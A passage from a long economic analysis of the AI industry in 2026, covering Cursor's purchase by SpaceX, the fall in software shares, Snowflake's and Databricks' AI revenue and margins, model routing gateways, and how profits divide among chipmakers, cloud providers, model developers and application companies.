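| Use in second period | 14.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Combined profit of the two companies | 43.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Benefit that users keep | 103.8 | 53.2 | 92.8 | 107.7 |

Removing the fee doubles use in the first period. In the second, the merged company can't use the newcomer's model, and when it has learned little from experience (k = 0.05), this costs the companies more than they saved. The companies gain from merging only when k is above about 0.12. Between that value and about 0.17, the merger leaves users worse off, and above 0.17 users gain too. Above about 0.19, the first developer would choose to keep the application company as a customer even without a merger, so the application company wouldn't have used the newcomer's model anyway.

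Coding assistants may have a fairly high k. Xu and colleagues use them as an example, because records of which suggestions programmers accept can help a company adapt the next version of the same model. But some of what the company learns carries over to other models. A test that checks whether a program works doesn't depend on which model wrote the program, and Cursor built Composer on a model from a company that hadn't been its main supplier.

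SpaceX's purchase of Cursor differs from this merger in other ways. The economic model assumes that the developers' AI models are about equally capable, so it leaves out the disadvantage of being tied to a weaker one. It also assumes no running costs, so merging saves the whole fee. In the earlier example, where Cursor paid $90 for a service that cost $45 to run, a merger with the supplier would have saved only the supplier's $45 profit. Cursor also merged with a developer trying to catch up, rather than with Anthropic, whose fees were the problem.

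Xu and colleagues also considered a merged company that can still use a newcomer's model for part of its work when that model gives a better return. Users are then better off than if the company could use only its own model. The November 2026 version of their paper describes Cursor as combining models from several developers, which is closer to this case than to a complete tie. If SpaceX later limited Cursor to Grok and Composer, Cursor's customers would bear more of the risk that those models fall behind.

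### Is coding a typical case?

Amodei called coding an early sign of what would happen in other fields. He thought it had grown fastest mainly because programmers know people who develop AI and enjoy trying new tools. Some form an opinion of a new release within two hours. The chief executive of a bank or insurer with 100,000 employees may understand the potential, but the company is organised to work in a certain way and takes a long time to change.

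Coding differs from other fields in more than speed. If speed were the only difference, application companies in other fields would face what Cursor faced a few years later. But model developers also employ many programmers, who can test a coding product on their own work all day. By July 2025 most of the code written at Anthropic involved Claude, according to Amodei. Anthropic has no comparable staff of insurance adjusters to test a product for insurers. Code is also easy to check, because you can run a program to see whether it works.

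**Customer service.** Intercom, an Anthropic customer, sells an AI agent named Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. Intercom introduced Fin at 99 cents per resolved conversation. If model fees came to 20 cents per conversation, Intercom would have 79 cents left for other costs and profit, which is much closer to Snowflake's position than to Cursor's. A model developer would then have more to gain per customer by selling its own service agent, but it would also have much more to build. A service agent has to look up orders, issue refunds within a company's rules and pass difficult cases to the right person, and each company uses different systems for this. Few of Fin's customers would switch to a model developer's agent until it could do all that.

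Fin's reported buyer is Salesforce, an application company whose software already holds many businesses' customer records. Cursor went to a buyer that could supply models and the machines to train them on. This difference suggests that a coding assistant mainly lacked computing power, while a customer service agent has more to gain from access to customers and their data.

Anthropic entered finance directly in July 2025 with Claude for Financial Services. The product draws on data from companies such as FactSet and S&P Global, which users generally have to license. A model can't infer last quarter's private-company valuations through better reasoning, so those suppliers can still sell their data even if analysts do all their work in Claude. Software that mainly helps analysts arrange the same data in a spreadsheet is easier to replace.

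Legal publishers are in a similar position. Thomson Reuters owns a large collection of edited case law and commentary, and it also sells a legal assistant built on other companies' models. The assistant competes with what Anthropic and OpenAI offer lawyers. The collection is more likely to complement their models, because a lawyer who asks Claude for precedents needs them to be real and up to date.

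In other cases there may be no application company, because the customer works directly with the model developer. Amodei described such work with the drug maker Novo Nordisk on clinical study reports, which summarise the results of a trial and normally take about nine weeks to write. Claude produced one in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. The drug maker's largest remaining cost was its employee's time.

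### The fall in software shares in 2026

Investors took the threat to other fields seriously in early 2026. On 30 January Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts and does other routine legal tasks. On 3 February Thomson Reuters' shares fell about 16%, and those of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, fell about 20%. Shares in many other software and data companies also fell that week.

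The plugins consisted largely of instructions and connections to other programs, and the legal one didn't come with a publisher's database. No customer could have replaced a major legal research service with it in two trading days. Investors were presumably reacting because the release suggested that Anthropic was willing to sell directly to lawyers and could enter a new profession with little work.

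A share price can fall that much without any loss of revenue in the near term. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share, with $25 reflecting profits expected over the next five years and $75 reflecting profits after that. If investors lower their estimate of the later profits by about 21%, the share price falls by $16, even though their forecast for the next five years hasn't changed.

This makes the investors' judgement hard to test against later results. MongoDB and Snowflake were both still growing fast late in the year, so spending on software had not collapsed generally. But both companies sell databases, which AI products also need, and they were never the most obvious candidates for replacement. A better test would be whether legal and financial publishers can renew their contracts at the old prices after their customers have used Claude or ChatGPT for several years. Many of those contracts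 run for more than a year, so even a customer that decided to leave in February might not have left yet.

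## What has happened to Snowflake and Databricks since AI models became a second supplier?

Snowflake and Databricks grew large while renting machines from cloud providers that compete with them. They now have a second group of suppliers, the AI model companies, which also sell products that could replace Snowflake's and Databricks's own. For example, a sales manager can now ask Databricks in plain English why orders fell in Spain. A foundation model works out which tables to search, writes the query, reads the results and drafts an answer. Databricks rents the machines that run the query from a cloud provider, and often rents the model too, from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Snowflake sells a similar service.

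### From owning a model to renting several

Databricks first tried to own the model. In mid-2023 it agreed to buy MosaicML, a two-year-old start-up, for $1.3 billion. MosaicML sold software that helped companies train language models on their own data, and had released some open-weight models. 虎嗅网's *拒绝670亿，最”凡尔赛”融资诞生* (2026) says Databricks began training and running AI models for businesses around this time. A bank, for example, could train a private model on years of loan records where they were already stored, and Databricks would charge for the work.

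In March 2024 Databricks released DBRX, an open-weight model with 132 billion parameters. It uses only about 36 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. Databricks said the model cost about $10 million to train, and in the company's own tests it beat the leading open-weight models. Three weeks later Meta released Llama 3, which did better on several standard tests and was also free to download. Snowflake released its own open-weight model, Arctic, in April 2024, and it didn't stay competitive for long either.

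Databricks could easily afford to lose $10 million, but keeping up with the best-funded developers would have cost far more, because they were moving towards training runs of $1 billion. Meta was also giving its models away, and a data platform gains little from owning a model slightly worse than one its customers can get elsewhere. The MosaicML purchase probably wasn't wasted, because Databricks still sells tools for training and adapting models, but by 2025 it was signing agreements to offer other companies' models.

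| Agreement | Announced | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks and Anthropic | March 2025 | Five years, about $100 million |
| Databricks and Google | June 2025 | No sum announced |
| Databricks and OpenAI | September 2025 | Several years, $100 million |
| Snowflake and Anthropic | December 2025 | Several years, $200 million |
| Snowflake and Google | January 2026 | No sum announced |
| Snowflake and OpenAI | February 2026 | Several years, $200 million |

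Databricks reportedly guaranteed OpenAI its $100 million even if customers used less. Such AI agreements are small next to the companies' cloud contracts. Snowflake's two agreements with known values total $400 million, a fifteenth of its latest spending commitment to AWS. But Snowflake spends more on AI than this comparison suggests, because the AWS contract also covers AI services.

Snowflake took years to reach three clouds, but both companies added three leading model developers in less than a year.

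### Faster growth, and how much of it is AI

Databricks publishes run-rate revenue for its AI products as well as for the whole company. The figures below come from its 2025 funding round announcement (Databricks), MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Databricks CEO Challenges the Narrative That AI Will Kill SaaS* and Tunguz.

| Databricks' run-rate revenue | September 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
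|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| AI products | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| AI products' share | 25% | 26% | 25% |

The AI products' share of Databricks' revenue has hardly changed since September, when the company announced that they had reached $1 billion. Tunguz wrote that they were growing faster than the rest of Databricks, from $1 billion to $1.7 billion in six months, but Databricks had announced the first figure nine months earlier. Between February and June, the AI products added about $300 million, while everything else added $1.2 billion. Most of these figures are thresholds that Databricks said it had passed, so a change of a point or two in the share means little. It is also unclear how much of the AI revenue comes from machine learning tools that Databricks sold long before it began renting language models from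 other companies.

AI could still be responsible for much of the other growth. A person might run five queries to investigate the fall in Spanish orders, while an agent might run 200, and Databricks would count the agent's queries as ordinary data processing. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks raises $5B more after annualized revenue tops $7B* (2026) reported that the company's warehousing product had passed a run rate of $1.5 billion by August 2026, more than double the year before. Lakebase, a newer database that Databricks markets for use by AI agents, had passed $100 million. Neither figure shows how many of the queries came from agents.

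Databricks hasn't announced a newer total than August's $7 billion. *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ghodsi said in an interview that autumn that the company was growing by 70% to 80% a year, compared with the official figure of over 80% in August. Growth may have slowed slightly, or Ghodsi may have been giving a rough figure.

Snowflake's growth started slower but sped up. Product revenue was $1.16 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 29% from a year earlier (Snowflake, 2025). Annual growth rose to 34% in the quarter to April 2026, 37% in the next quarter and 45% in the quarter to October 2026, when product revenue was $1.68 billion. Customers Snowflake already had a year earlier were spending 29% more than they did then.

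Snowflake has two main AI products. CoCo is an agent that writes code and builds data pipelines, and CoWork answers business users' questions and carries out tasks for them. In December 2025, Snowflake said its AI revenue had reached a run rate of $100 million, about a tenth of what Databricks was reporting, though the two companies may count AI revenue differently. By October 2026, 32% of Snowflake's users were using CoCo, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. People who used only CoWork made up 21% of the growth in users that quarter, up from 5% the quarter before.

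Sridhar Ramaswamy, Snowflake's chief executive, argued on a call with analysts that AI helps the company's older business because customers move more data into Snowflake for agents to use, which then increases demand for its AI products (Wheatley). The timing fits his argument, but other things changed too. Snowflake bought Observe, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, and signed its largest three-year contract ever, worth $100 million a year. The value of work that customers have contracted for but not yet used grew by 21%, compared with 30% a quarter earlier. Snowflake expects product revenue growth to slow to 40% or 41% in the quarter to January, according to EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026).

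Still, neither company looks like a victim of AI so far. The harder question is how much of the new revenue they keep.

### What Snowflake keeps of each new dollar

Snowflake's adjusted gross margin on product revenue fell from 76% to 72.6% in the year to October 2026. This drop of 3.4 percentage points is an average over all of Snowflake's business, most of which existed a year earlier, so it may understate how much lower the margin was on new revenue. Comparing the two quarters shows how much Snowflake earned on the revenue it added.

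| Quarter to October, $ millions | 2025 | 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product revenue | 1,158 | 1,682 | 524 |
| Direct costs | 278 | 461 | 183 |
| Gross profit | 880 | 1,221 | 341 |
| Gross margin | 76% | 72.6% | 65% |

Snowflake therefore kept about 65 cents of each added dollar of revenue after direct costs, compared with 76 cents of the average dollar a year earlier. Because Snowflake rounds its published margins, the first figure could be from 64 to 66 cents. Gross profit still rose by 39%, so the new business left Snowflake much better off.

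Model fees are only part of the $183 million. Snowflake also rents more machines when customers store more data and run more queries, and it needs specialised chips when it runs open-weight models itself. Customer support also adds to direct costs. The 65% is therefore the margin on all the new business. If the older kind of work is as profitable as before, the margin on AI work must be lower than 65%.

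Suppose that everything except AI work still had a 76% margin in 2026. If AI work had a 30% margin, it would need to make up about 7% of product revenue, or $124 million in the quarter, to bring the average down to 72.6%. At a 50% margin, it would need to make up 13%, or $220 million. Snowflake doesn't publish AI work's margin or its share of product revenue, but a fairly small amount of low-margin work is enough to explain the fall.

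Management gave the same explanation when Snowflake cut its full-year margin forecast to 73.5%, from 75% in May (Snowflake, 2026). Floering, the new chief financial officer, said the cut was mainly because AI products had sold better than expected. Asked about the low margins, Snowflake's managers said they were prioritizing adoption of CoCo and CoWork for now. This makes sense if customers who start with CoWork go on to run more queries. Otherwise, much less profitable products will make up a growing share of a business that had a 76% margin.

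Snowflake has paid for the extra costs partly by hiring fewer people. It added a net 353 employees in the first nine months of its financial year, compared with about 1,200 in the same months a year earlier. Its adjusted operating margin rose by 5.8 percentage points to 17% even as its gross margin fell, and it expects to report an ordinary profit, with stock awards included, in the quarter to January 2028. In effect, money that might have gone to new employees is going to suppliers of computing and models. This can't continue indefinitely, because once hiring is near zero, the next rise in model costs has to come out of profit or prices. (Snowflake added just 19 people in the latest quarter.)

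Databricks has the same problem but publishes less about it. SiliconANGLE's *The AGI moment?* (2026) reports that Ghodsi told CNBC in June that margins were shrinking as customers deployed huge numbers of agents. Databricks' billing could make the decline look worse than Snowflake's. In the earlier invented example, Databricks made a gross profit of $65 on a classic customer's $70, a margin of 93%. If that customer also buys $30 of AI services with a 30% margin, Databricks' gross profit rises to $74, but its margin falls by 19 points to 74%. Snowflake's margin started at 65% because it pays for the machines, and the same purchase would lower it by eight points.

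### Making the models compete

Both companies are trying to use competition among their suppliers to bring costs down. In August 2026, Snowflake announced a model gateway called Cortex AI Gateway, automatic routing in its main AI products and access to more open-weight models, according to クラウド Watch's *Snowflake、AI運用統合基盤「Cortex AI Gateway」や動的モデルルーティング機能を発表* (2026). Databricks' version, Unity AI Gateway, became generally available that month and offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In June, Databricks had added budgets, cost monitoring and Smart Routing, which picks a model for each task (SiliconANGLE's *Key takeaways from day two of the Databricks Data + AI Summit* (2026)).

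Such a gateway first checks that the person or agent making a request is allowed to use the data and the model, and that the department hasn't used up its budget. It then chooses a model, passes on the request and records the cost. Choosing well is the hard part, because the gateway has to estimate how difficult a task is before any model has tried it.

A gateway could save a company a lot of money. In the earlier example, summarising a contract cost 30 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 0.3 cents with GPT-6 Luna. A company that summarises 100,000 contracts a month would pay $30,000 if it sent them all to Astra. If a gateway sent 70% of them to Luna, then redid on Astra the tenth of those that failed a check, the bill would fall to about $11,300, a saving of 62%. But any of Luna's mistakes that the check missed could easily cost the company more than it saved, especially if a lawyer relied on the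 summaries.

Who keeps the saving depends on how the data platform charges. If it charges 40 cents per summary whichever model it uses, its gross profit on the 100,000 summaries rises from $10,000 to about $28,700. If it charges the model's fee plus a third, the customer's bill falls with the fee and the platform's gross profit drops from $10,000 to about $3,800. A gateway can therefore reduce the income of the company that runs it. Databricks and Snowflake still have good reason to offer one, because a customer who is afraid of the bill may not use agents at all. Ghodsi said customers asked him about cost more than anything else. Another reason is that customers could get routing from OpenRouter or another independent gateway.

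Routing gives the platforms some bargaining power that they never had over AWS, because models are much easier to swap than storage. But if a platform has guaranteed a developer a payment, as Databricks reportedly did with OpenAI, sending work elsewhere saves nothing until the guarantee has been used up. And if only one model can do a difficult task reliably, the platform can't threaten to send that task to another. Ramaswamy's list of ways to improve margins starts with negotiating better prices from model developers and the large cloud providers. It also includes running open-weight models on Snowflake's own chips, which would remove the developer's fee but require Snowflake to keep expensive hardware busy.

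### Where people ask their questions

The sales manager could also ask Claude or ChatGPT about Spain. The model developer's agent would connect to the data platform, fetch the figures and write the answer, and the manager might never open Databricks or Snowflake. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake, Databricks and the model makers* (2026), by the analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert, treats this as a bigger contest than the one between Snowflake and Databricks. They expect agents to become the place where office work gets done, which would put Snowflake in competition with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce.

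A data platform might lose little directly when a customer switches from its AI agent to Claude. Suppose the customer pays the platform $20 for storage, $80 for running queries and $40 for the agent. Storage and queries together earn the platform a gross profit of $75, while the agent earns only $12 because most of its price goes on model fees and computing. If the customer switches to Claude, the platform loses the $12. But if Claude runs twice as many queries on the platform as people used to, the platform gains about $60 in gross profit. On these figures, it would earn more from running a popular outside agent's queries than from selling an unpopular agent of its own.

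The danger comes later, once people work mainly in Claude and may not care which software runs the query. Both platforms now support open table formats, so a cheaper query engine can often read the same files. A customer who switched engines would stop paying the $80 for queries, which is where most of the profit is. Snowflake might keep the $20 for storage, but classic Databricks customers store their data in their own cloud accounts, so Databricks could be left with no revenue from them.

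Vellante and Gilbert add another reason to want the user's attention. The software behind an agent can learn from the agent's conversations with employees, which show how they interpret the data and which answers they reject. Vellante and Gilbert think the winner will be the company that connects the agent and this software most tightly. That favours a platform with its own agent, but it equally favours a model developer that can build the software behind its agent.

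Databricks' main answer is that AI models are replaceable. In an interview reported in 许's *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR！“当红炸子鸡”Databrick讲述“企业级AI的核心护城河*, Ron Gabrisko, the company's chief revenue officer, argued that models will become more alike and customers will switch between them, but that a company's data, its access rules and the meaning of its business terms will last. For example, the finance department may define an active customer as anyone who paid this quarter, while marketing counts anyone who logged in. A model without the right definition can write a valid query and still give the wrong number.

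Databricks' agent, Genie, draws on a store of such definitions that it builds from the customer's data. In June, Ghodsi said that "Genie One computes whereas other agents recite". This sales pitch was rather unfair, since Claude and ChatGPT can also write and run queries if they have access to the database. Gabrisko said that he used Genie to forecast Databricks' revenue with an error of about 1% to 2%. It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy comes from Genie without knowing how accurate the company's forecasts were before.

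Snowflake makes much the same argument about definitions, and it is also trying to win business users directly. Ramaswamy presented CoWork as a way to reach people who use applications, as well as Snowflake's traditional engineering users (24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake CEO Ramaswamy explains CoWork and the AI flywheel bet* (2026)). He said the money for it came mostly from reporting tools that customers no longer needed. One customer, the bus company Flix, replaced a set of business applications with CoWork. So Snowflake is doing to application companies what it fears model developers might do to it. It is also preparing for customers who start somewhere else by connecting its AI services to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for choosing models and building agents.

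The argument about data and definitions is strongest where access rules are strict. A hospital can't let an agent read every patient's file, and it would rather not set up its permissions again for each new model. But definitions are much easier to copy than a petabyte of records. Snowflake sells a tool that infers business definitions nobody has written down, and a model developer could presumably infer many of them too if its agent had access to enough of a customer's queries.

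AI is also making it easier to change data platforms. Cisco used CoCo to move 1.2 petabytes of business data to Snowflake and finished a year ahead of schedule. In the quarter to October, 55% of moves to Snowflake used its AI migration tools, up from 43% the quarter before. Snowflake also sells software that lets customers bring over programs written for Spark, Databricks' original product, with fewer changes. The difficulty of moving has been one of the main reasons customers stayed with a platform, and agents that can rewrite a company's old queries for Snowflake can also rewrite them for Databricks or Microsoft's Fabric.

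## Who earns the revenue and the profit from AI now?

When a company uses Snowflake's AI agent, Snowflake passes part of the payment to a model developer such as Anthropic. Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing, much of it from cloud providers, which in turn spend heavily on chips from Nvidia and other designers. In late 2026, chip companies earned most of the profit in this chain. Nvidia's operating profit was more than four times AWS's, while Anthropic and OpenAI both made losses.

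### Four levels in one quarter

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and 93% of it came from products for data centres. Its gross margin was about 75%. Anthropic published its results for July to September in an amended version of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, but The Wall Street Journal saw documents on its results for the same months, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

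| Latest quarter | Level | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| AWS | Cloud provider | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| Anthropic | Model developer | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | Model developer | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −109% |
| All AI products | Applications | No combined accounts | – | – |

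Adding up these revenues would count some dollars several times, and much of AWS's business has nothing to do with AI. Still, the differences in profit are too large for either problem to explain.

OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, which also excludes pay in shares and some charitable donations.

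Part of the gap between the two developers probably comes from their different customers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom presumably pay nothing. Anthropic got 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by use, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. OpenAI is moving in the same direction, and its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter to more than half of its revenue.

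Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, much larger than its operating loss. But $21.9 billion of this was an accounting charge on financing such as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes become more valuable as the company does, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a similar charge of $94 billion for the first nine months, when Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash.

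### Serving a model and training the next one

Anthropic makes a lot of money on the models it has already trained. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the gross margin was about 85%, which matches the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

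This was far above outside estimates. Anthropic had 52% of its second-quarter revenue left after paying for all its computing, including computing for research. PitchBook (2026) had used data on computing to put that quarter's gross margin at about 44%.

Anthropic's 85% gross margin is somewhat high because of how it accounts for sales through cloud providers. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, the provider keeps a cut. Anthropic records this cut under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so it doesn't reduce the gross margin. Counting only Anthropic's share would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Treating cuts of that size as a direct cost would bring the gross margin down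 to between 75% and 79%, about the same as Snowflake's.

Research then uses up most of the gross profit.

| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $100 |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | $15 |
| Research, including training | $9.7 billion | $60 |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion | $30 |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion | −$4 |

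Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research, but Anthropic spent only $8.945 billion on all computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion is therefore probably the whole research budget, including salaries. Even so, at least $6.5 billion of computing must have gone to uses other than serving paying customers.

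If Anthropic had spent nothing on research, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion in the half-year, a margin of 55%. This supports Amodei's claim that a finished model can earn back its cost, though no developer can stop training for long. AWS also has to keep replacing its machines, but its 39% margin already deducts their depreciation.

Computing and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

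Customers are also keeping some of the benefit through lower prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was about 5% of second-quarter revenue. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively.

### Is OpenAI's revenue $50 billion or $70 billion?

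In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $70 billion. The figure in OpenAI's own accounts was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the higher figure used Anthropic's method of counting sales through cloud partners.

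If a customer buys $100 worth of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it receives. The correct accounting treatment depends on whether the developer is the "principal", which controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product, or an "agent", which helps someone else sell it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

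Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, the provider keeps $20, and running the model costs the developer $15. If the developer records the full $100 as revenue, the provider would normally record only its $20. If the developer records only its $80 share, the provider would record the full $100 as revenue and the $80 it passes on as a cost.

| Invented figures for a $100 sale | Developer counts full sale | Developer counts its share |
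|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Developer's gross margin | 85% | 81% |
| Left for research and other costs | $65 | $65 |
| Cloud provider's revenue from the sale | $20 | $100 |
| Developer's part of the two revenues combined | 83% | 44% |

The developer has $65 left either way, and the customer pays the same price. But comparing only revenue would suggest that model developers dominate in the first case and that cloud providers are slightly ahead in the second, even though the sales are identical. Operating profit in dollars is the same in both cases, so it is a more reliable way to compare the layers.

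Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also depends on whether revenue includes all partner sales or only the developers' shares of them. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. With partner sales counted in full, that was about $10 billion more than OpenAI's September figure. If only the developers' shares were counted, Anthropic would have had $72 billion to $75 billion, and its lead would have been at least $22 billion. The lead would grow because partners' cuts are much larger relative to OpenAI's revenue than to Anthropic's.

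Some of OpenAI's $20 billion gap may come from a new contract rather than from accounting. In April 2026, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. If the $70 billion included those sales, part of it was money that OpenAI does not receive.

### Supplier, investor, reseller and rival

Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns shares in it, sells access to Claude through Google Cloud, and competes with it through its own Gemini models. If a bank on Google Cloud chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a Gemini sale. But it still collects a cut of the Claude sale, may rent out the machines that run Claude, and benefits as a shareholder if Anthropic does well. Google's h in the earlier hosting condition is therefore high, so it has little reason to refuse to host Claude.

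The investments don't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its original prospectus, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the listing.

Microsoft charged OpenAI for computing on Azure and, under an exclusive arrangement, was once the only large cloud provider that could resell OpenAI's models. In April 2026 the two companies changed their agreement to let OpenAI sell through any cloud. OpenAI and AWS then announced Bedrock Managed Agents, which runs agents built on OpenAI's models inside AWS's systems for identity, permissions and logging.

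Under the new terms, described in Stratechery, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology through 2032, though other companies may now get similar rights. Microsoft is also still a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Thompson thought Microsoft gave up its exclusive position to protect its investment in OpenAI. Many large companies wanted to use models on the cloud where they already kept their data, and Anthropic could sell to them on AWS while OpenAI couldn't. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 such companies would move work to Azure to get OpenAI's models, and the other 90 would buy Claude. If Microsoft earned $30 from each of the 10, it would make $300. If OpenAI could sell on AWS and 60 of the 100 bought its models there, Microsoft would make more than that by earning just over $5 from each through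 its revenue share and its shareholding. A supplier that owns part of a developer may therefore want that developer to sell through a rival.

Snowflake made a similar move when it expanded from AWS to Azure and Google Cloud. Model developers resemble AWS, but they also resemble Snowflake in that they rent machines from competitors, use those competitors' sales channels, and try to be available on every cloud.

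Model developers spend a much larger share of their revenue on suppliers than Snowflake does, though. Snowflake's contract with AWS averages about 21% of its recent revenue, while Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic's suppliers earned AWS's average margin on that spending, they would have made an operating profit of about $22 on every $100 of Anthropic's revenue, while Anthropic lost $3. Long AI contracts may be less profitable than AWS's average business, but even at a small fraction of that margin, the suppliers would have earned more than Anthropic.

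One of those suppliers is SpaceX, which owns Cursor. SpaceX's prospectus records a contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can afford the first year. After that it will need to keep growing or raise more money.

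Anthropic's customers have promised far less. At the end of September, they had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, and Kahn points out that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. But customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, whereas Snowflake's existing customers were spending 29% more.

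Anthropic still depends on a few large buyers, but less than it did. In 2025 two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, Cursor paid Anthropic about $550 million that year. A Cursor employee remembered a much higher share, 40% to 50% of revenue, which could have been true earlier. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%, and for 21% in the third quarter alone.

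### What application companies keep

Applications are the hardest level to measure. Most companies that sell them are private, and listed software companies often combine AI revenue with their other revenue. The study described earlier, of 262 listed software companies, stops in early 2023, before most of today's AI products existed.

*Closing the Gap*, by the market research firm TBR, estimates 2025 revenue at $235 billion for AI servers and related systems, under $50 billion for AI cloud services and about $25 billion for "AI services". The last group includes OpenAI and Anthropic along with Microsoft, Google Cloud and others, so it isn't a measure of independent applications. Anthropic alone accounted for $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025.

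TBR gives no gross margins. The margins we have come from individual companies, such as Cursor, which Sacra put just above break-even in April 2026. Cursor is a poor guide to other companies' margins because it sells to heavy users of expensive models. A product that sends a model a few short requests a day could have a margin close to that of ordinary software.

Even a proper survey could mislead, depending on how it averaged margins. Suppose there are 100 AI application companies. Ten have grown very fast and have revenue of $100 million each and a gross margin of 20%. The other 90 have revenue of $2 million each and a margin of 70%. The average company's margin is 65%, but together the companies keep only 28% of their combined revenue as gross profit. A founder choosing a business might care about the first number, but the second measures how much application companies keep after paying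 their suppliers, and it depends mostly on a few large companies with big model bills.

Application companies can reduce those bills by switching suppliers, and they may also switch when a supplier starts competing with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. The switch reduces what Spellbook pays a direct competitor, but most of the money still goes to a model developer.

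### Will the profits stay at the bottom?

TBR expects the current division to reverse as businesses use more AI agents, with revenue moving from chips and servers to the software that controls the work. Its estimates overstate how much revenue would have to move, because they compare the full price of servers, which cloud providers rent out for years, with a single year's spending on cloud services. If the $235 billion of servers sold in 2025 last five years, they cost their owners $47 billion a year, close to TBR's estimate for cloud services.

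This timing alone can make chip companies look dominant while the industry is building capacity. In the example below, each machine costs $100, lasts five years, and earns the cloud provider $40 a year in rent.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Machines in use | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Chip company's revenue | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
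| Cloud provider's revenue | $400 | $1,200 | $2,800 | $3,600 |

In year 4 the cloud provider buys half as many new machines as in year 3. The chip company's revenue therefore halves and falls below the cloud provider's, even though customers are using more machines than ever and nobody has cut prices or invented a better chip.

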